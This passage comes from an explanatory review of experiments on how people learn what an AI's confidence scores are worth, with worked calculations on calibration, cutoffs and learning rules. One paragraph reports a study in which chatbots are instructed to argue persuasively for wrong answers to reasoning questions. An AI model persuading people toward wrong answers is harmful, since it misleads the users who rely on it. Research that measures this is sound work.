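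A model's calibration also depends on the information it is given. Sánchez had models answer the same questions with and without irrelevant documents in the folder. In the top band, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 95% to 89% with the irrelevant documents, while its average confidence fell by only one point. A correction the developer had measured without those documents would have missed most of that drop. Li and colleagues found that a confidence score trained only on cases with complete evidence did worse on every measure than one trained on cases with varying amounts of evidence.

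In a more extreme example, *EarthRecord* (2026) had models answer questions about changes in land and water using satellite data. The researchers altered the data from one satellite instrument, for instance by scaling down its readings of plant growth from a certain year onward. Among the runs where models got a question wrong with the altered data after answering it correctly with the original data, 226 had confidence scores for both versions. Average confidence in these runs fell only from 86% to 79%. Users could have learned almost nothing about these failures from a calibration curve based on the original data, because the scores hardly changed when the answers became wrong.

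## Experiments on learning what AI confidence is worth

Users often see an AI's uncorrected confidence scores and have to learn from experience what the scores mean. Li and Steyvers tested this learning most directly, with an AI whose scores were the only useful information.

### Four kinds of AI

On each trial, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second. They then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so watching them did not help. The AI was right half the time, so a participant who always accepted its answer, or always rejected it, would score about 50%. Each correct judgment earned one cent, and the experiment typically took nine minutes.

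Li and Steyvers randomly assigned the 200 participants to four conditions. For each condition, the table gives the typical score for right and wrong answers, the best rule, and participants' accuracy in the first and last ten of the 50 trials.

| Condition | Right answers | Wrong answers | Best rule | First ten | Last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
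| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | Accept above 73% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | Accept above 27% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI ended up as accurate as people with the standard one. At first they accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but by the last ten trials they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

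In every condition except the reversed one, a good part of this improvement came from learning that the score was worth using, rather than from correcting a bias. Someone who accepted every answer scored above 50%, and guessed at exactly 50%, would have been right about 97% of the time in the standard condition from the first trial. Participants in that condition began at 62%, so they must have relied on the scores much less. The same rule would have been right about 75% of the time in the overconfident condition and about 3% in the reversed one, while participants began at 55% and 42%.

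### A cutoff in a different place

The distributions that Li and Steyvers used determine exactly how accuracy depended on confidence. On the log-odds scale, the overconfident AI's scores had an average of 2 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 and therefore a variance of 0.25. Right and wrong answers were equally common, so the odds that an answer was right equal the height of the first normal curve divided by the height of the second. If x is the log-odds of the displayed confidence, taking logarithms gives

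log-odds of being right = (x² − (x − 2)²) / (2 × 0.25) = 8x − 8

The slope of 8 is the distance between the two averages, 2, divided by the variance.

A displayed confidence of 70% has log-odds of about 0.85, so the log-odds of being right are about −1.2, a probability of 23%. At a displayed confidence of 80%, the log-odds of being right are about 3.1, a probability of 96%. Accounting for the rounding of the scores changes these probabilities to about 26% and 95%. The next table gives the accuracy without this rounding in all four conditions.

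| Confidence | Standard | Overconfident | Underconfident | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | under 1% | 4% | over 99% |
| 30% | under 1% | under 1% | 77% | over 99% |
| 40% | 4% | under 1% | 99% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | under 1% | over 99% | 50% |
| 60% | 96% | 1% | over 99% | 4% |
| 70% | over 99% | 23% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 80% | over 99% | 96% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 90% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | under 1% |

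Even the standard AI was far from calibrated, since its answers were right 96% of the time when it displayed 60% confidence. The first three conditions differed mainly in the confidence score at which accuracy jumped. A participant with the overconfident AI could do almost as well as possible by learning to reject answers with scores of 70% or below, without learning the rest of the curve.

A mathematical result helps explain why this was a fairly easy case. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures learning by regret, the total amount a learner loses compared with someone who uses the best rule from the start. If accuracy can depend on confidence in any way, then for every learner there is some task where regret grows at least as fast as the square root of the product of the number of confidence levels and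 the number of trials. If higher confidence never means lower accuracy, the learner only needs to find a cutoff, so regret need not grow with the number of levels. (In the full version, the person also has their own opinion and needs a cutoff for each level of it.) The paper's algorithm is not meant as a model of human learning. It only considers rules that accept answers above some score, so in the reversed condition it could do no better than accept or reject nearly everything and be right half the time.

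High scores remained trustworthy in the overconfident condition, so participants did not have to learn, as users of some real models must, that an answer shown at 95% confidence is often wrong. Raising the cutoff for trusting an answer from 50% to 73% would not help someone whose AI gives every answer a confidence of at least 90%, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in one of Sánchez's tests.

The scores in the experiment also separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well. In every condition except the reversed one, a randomly chosen right answer would have a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 99.8% of the time. For Kimi K2.6's diagnoses of abdominal disease, described earlier, the figure was 68.6%. With scores like Kimi's, people would need many more trials to find even a simple cutoff, and they would still accept many wrong answers using the best one.

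### What changes after a mistake

Li and Steyvers also fitted a model of how participants learned. It assumes that people convert displayed confidence into perceived accuracy with the linear-in-log-odds formula, where b is now their baseline trust in the AI and w their sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, the model calculates a prediction error by subtracting the perceived accuracy from 1 if the AI was right, or from 0 if it was wrong. It then makes two changes:

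new b = old b + learning rate × error

new w = old w + learning rate × error × log-odds of confidence

There are separate learning rates for b and w, and each of these differs according to whether the AI was right or wrong.

On average, participants started with a b of 0.60 and a w of 0.69, so they expected an answer displayed with 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time, and one displayed with 90% confidence to be right about 89% of the time. The starting values of w varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the average does not describe a belief that everyone shared.

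Suppose someone with these average values sees the overconfident AI give a wrong answer with 70% confidence. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, so the perceived accuracy is 77% and the error is −0.77. For wrong answers in this condition, the estimated learning rates were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. Baseline trust falls by 0.35, to 0.25, while sensitivity falls by only 0.03, to 0.66. The next time the AI displays 70%, the person will expect it to be right 69% of the time.

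Over 50 trials, baseline trust fell to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity (w) rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in these two conditions and in the standard one. If w is 2.8, perceived accuracy passes 50% at a displayed confidence of about 66% for the overconfident AI and 29% for the underconfident one. These thresholds are not far from the best cutoffs, which are 73% and 27%.

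The learned curves were much less steep than the true ones, whose slope was 8. With the overconfident AI, the final values correspond to a perceived accuracy of about 62% at a displayed confidence of 70%, where the AI was right 23% of the time. People may have flattened the jump, as Byun's participants did when they learned an S-shaped curve. But the model treats perceived accuracy as the probability that a person will accept the answer, so someone who knew the curve perfectly but answered inconsistently would seem to have learned a flatter one. These explanations are hard to distinguish using only judgments of "Correct" or "Wrong."

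Similar caution applies to the learning rates. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for sensitivity was 0.55 after right answers and 0.05 after wrong ones. With the underconfident AI, the rates were 0.04 and 0.49. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the most informative errors. Part of the pattern may also have a simpler explanation. In each condition, the low rate is for answers whose scores centred on 50%, where the log-odds are zero. Those answers could hardly have changed w at any learning rate, so they provide little evidence about what the rate was.

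### Who failed to learn the reversal

Accuracy averaged 69% in the reversed condition but varied widely between people. Li and Steyvers classified anyone whose accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or less as a non-learner. In the reversed condition, 44% of people were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each other condition. If the non-learners were right about half the time at the end, the rest must have averaged about 84%, making them nearly as accurate as people in the other conditions.

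Twenty trials are too few to classify everyone correctly. Someone who guesses on every trial has about a 13% chance of being classified as a learner, and someone whose true accuracy is 70% has about a 23% chance of being classified as a non-learner. These errors can't account for the difference between conditions, but they make the 44% figure approximate.

In the fitted model, both groups began with a positive average sensitivity. By the last trial, the learners' average was −2.15, so they expected higher scores to mean lower accuracy. The non-learners' average was 0.01, so they had ended up ignoring confidence rather than trusting it. Sensitivity that shifts gradually from positive to negative passes through zero, and the non-learners may have stopped there or run out of trials.

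The two groups' learning rates for sensitivity differed greatly:

| Outcome | Learners | Non-learners |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| AI wrong | 0.50 | 0.015 |

Suppose the AI is wrong at a displayed confidence of 90%, and a participant has a b of 0.60 and a sensitivity, w, of 0.59, the averages at the start of this condition. Perceived accuracy is 87%, so the error is −0.87, and the log-odds of 90% are 2.20. A single confident mistake reverses the sign of a learner's sensitivity, which falls by 0.96 to −0.37, while a non-learner's falls by only 0.03, to 0.56.

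At the non-learners' rates, a typical wrong answer lowers sensitivity by about 0.01 and a typical right answer by about 0.02. About 25 of each would bring it from 0.59 to roughly zero, where the non-learners finished. If they had kept learning at the same rates, another 50 trials might have given many of them a negative sensitivity. This would fit Brehmer's finding that students with negative cues eventually caught up, but Schmitt and Dudycha's students showed no such progress in 150 trials. The non-learners' average final sensitivity of 0.01 could also reflect a mix of people who still trusted high scores and others who had begun to distrust them.

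By the standards of the older experiments, the reversal should have been easy to detect, because there was only one cue and its log-odds correlated at about −.89 with whether the AI was right. Fewer than 5% of the scores were displayed as 50%, so participants saw few of the middle values that make the direction of a relation hard to see.

The numbers in these experiments, however, were called "confidence". A person might fail to learn the relation because they expect any relation to be positive, or because they know what "confidence" normally means. Giving the same numbers a neutral name, such as "signal strength", would help separate these explanations, since the new name should improve learning only if the word "confidence" is part of the problem.

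### When people don't find out who was right

Unlike participants who get feedback after every trial, most users of AI do not find out immediately whether each answer was right. Someone who asks for medical or legal information may never find out, or may find out months later, when many other things have affected the outcome.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had people identify the city in a photograph, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right 70% of the time, but its average confidence was 60% (unconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident), depending on the group. In the first experiment, 126 people completed ten practice tasks without feedback. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI then recognised that it was overconfident. On 30 further tasks, seeing the AI's answers raised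 accuracy by 7.2 percentage points in the overconfident group, compared with 11.9 in the calibrated group.

A second experiment, with 126 new people, added feedback during practice and an explicit statement of whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. This time 31 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI recognised the overconfidence. The statement probably helped more than the feedback, because ten outcomes are weak evidence. An AI with 80% accuracy would get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

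Although the participants recognised that the AI was overconfident, their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly more than without the help. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones. They also came to trust its answers less, although it was as accurate as before. Rejecting an answer here meant relying on their own judgment, which was right about 65% of the time without the AI, whereas in the dot experiment it only meant predicting that the AI was wrong. Someone who learns that an AI is overconfident therefore also needs to know whether it is still more accurate than they are.

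People may fail to correct for a constant bias in an adviser's confidence even after seeing many outcomes. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, had 60 people watch two fictitious advisers answer 120 questions, with the right answer shown each time. In the main tests, the advisers were equally accurate, but one was calibrated and the other was underconfident for half the participants and overconfident for the rest. Participants then made 60 bets on questions where the advisers disagreed, using only the advisers' answers and confidence.

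To correct for the bias, participants should have treated the underconfident adviser as about 15 points more confident than stated. Instead, they slightly favoured the calibrated adviser when the two stated equal confidence. As a group, they did not consistently correct for the overconfident adviser either. But when two advisers were equally confident and differed in accuracy, participants' choices shifted by about 13 points, close to the best possible shift of 15. They had evidently learned how accurate each adviser was, but not how to adjust stated confidence.

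This is hard to reconcile with the success of people who had the overconfident AI in the dot experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that Stanciu and Fiser's participants watched during the learning phase and got no feedback on their bets, whereas Li and Steyvers's participants made a judgment every time and immediately learned whether it was correct. Stanciu and Fiser's participants also had to track two advisers and put their confidence on a common scale to choose between them, while participants in the dot experiment needed only a cutoff for one AI's confidence.

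Feedback also helps people tell a consistently reliable AI from a consistently unreliable one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with chatbots instructed to argue for particular answers. Across the experiments, when people got feedback after each conversation, consistently helpful chatbots persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without feedback, the study found no advantage for the helpful chatbots, which persuaded people 38% of the time, compared with 48% for the wrong ones. Each person had only five conversations, and the chatbots were trying to persuade them, so people might do better with a confidence score presented without arguments. Still, the result makes it doubtful that users will notice an AI is unreliable just by talking to it.

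People who can judge the question themselves have another source of evidence, because they can see how often an adviser agrees with them. If a person is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a two-choice question with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree on 62% of questions with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and on 54% with an adviser who is right 60% of the time. A 20-point difference in the advisers' accuracy therefore produces only an 8-point difference in agreement.

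In Pescetelli and Yeung's *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2020), 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots, 23 of them without feedback. They completed 500 trials with four simulated human advisers. Two advisers were always right when they said they were sure, while the other two sounded sure regardless of their accuracy. Participants rated the first two as more competent, and feedback made no significant difference to this. However, the group without feedback showed only a borderline effect when analysed separately, so it's unclear how much they had learned. None of the advisers was more accurate when unsure. Pescetelli and Yeung also found that an adviser's agreement misled people when the two made correlated errors, which is a risk with any AI that makes the same mistakes as its users.

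### Confident mistakes at the top of the scale

No published experiment appears to have given people a real chance to learn, over repeated trials, that an AI or human adviser's accuracy rose and then fell with confidence. The closest is the betting game in Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. For each of 60 invented questions, participants saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, bet up to ten cents on whether the answer was right, and then saw the outcome.

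For one group, the AI gave ten answers with informative scores, then five wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more with informative scores. The informative scores ran from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. The table shows the expected number of answers in each range over the whole session.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
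| 20–45% | 0 | 11.8 | 0% |
| 45–55% | 9.6 | 4.7 | 67% |
| 55–70% | 14.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 70–85% | 14.4 | 2.5 | 85% |
| 85–100% | 0 | 2.5 | 0% |

Across the 60 trials, the relation between displayed confidence and accuracy is an inverted U, and every answer displayed above 85% was wrong. But all those scores came in trials 11 to 15. Participants saw only two or three of them on average and none after trial 15, so the experiment can't show whether they learned to distrust scores that high.

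They did become more cautious elsewhere. They bet about 5 cents on average, and 78% of their bets were correct, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group without the five mistakes. After the mistakes, they earned about 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2, although the AI's scores were as informative as before. Five right answers with low scores reduced trust less.

The learning rule that Li and Steyvers fitted would produce the same loss of trust in moderate scores. Suppose a person with the average starting values sees a wrong answer at 95% and learns at the rates estimated for the overconfident condition. Baseline trust falls from 0.60 to 0.17, and sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.55. Perceived accuracy then falls more at a score of 70% (from 77% to 65%) than at 95% (from 93% to 86%), even though the wrong answer had the higher score. More practice would never let this learner represent an inverted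 U, because perceived accuracy under the linear-in-log-odds formula can't rise and then fall as the score increases.

People may well use a more flexible rule when they need one, as they did in the older experiments on inverted-U relations. To test this, experimenters would have to show unreliable high scores alongside reliable moderate ones throughout the session, and check whether people came to accept the moderate scores and reject the high ones. They would also need to look at each person's answers, not just averages.

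### Learning alongside one's own judgment

The white blood cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested whether seeing an AI's scores improved people's own later probability estimates. Participants judged 100 cells with feedback, another 100 with the AI's prediction shown after each judgment, and then 180 alone. Calibration improved only in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, where the average squared gap between estimates and true frequencies fell from .063 to .041. This group didn't improve more than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones, so its members had probably copied the AI's general level of caution. This fits earlier evidence that people's confidence drifts towards an AI's, which *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) calls confidence alignment.

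Participants in the dot experiment had no useful judgment of their own, but most people who use an AI have some knowledge of the subject. They need to learn when the AI is more likely to be right than they are, and they can't work this out from the score alone, even if it is perfectly calibrated. In Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, 703 people played 24 rounds of a card game. They saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise the guess after seeing an AI's calibrated confidence that the card was red.

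For one group, the experimenters chose the visible cards so that people tended to see too few red cards when the pile held more red than the AI's score implied, and too many when it held less. So at a given AI score, seeing more red cards was a sign that the pile was less red. People still treated both the cards and the AI's score as positive cues. When their first guess was the worse choice, they were at least 15 percentage points less likely to correct it than people in the other two groups, whose visible cards agreed better with the AI. The AI was equally well calibrated in all three groups, so correcting its scores for average accuracy would not have removed the difference.

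Li and Steyvers tested everyone in a single short session with an AI that never changed, so it is also uncertain how long people remember what they have learned. People may apply some of what they learn to questions where it doesn't hold. When Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia and maths questions and made the AI confidently wrong on only one kind, people bet less on both kinds afterwards, though the drop was larger for the kind with the mistakes.
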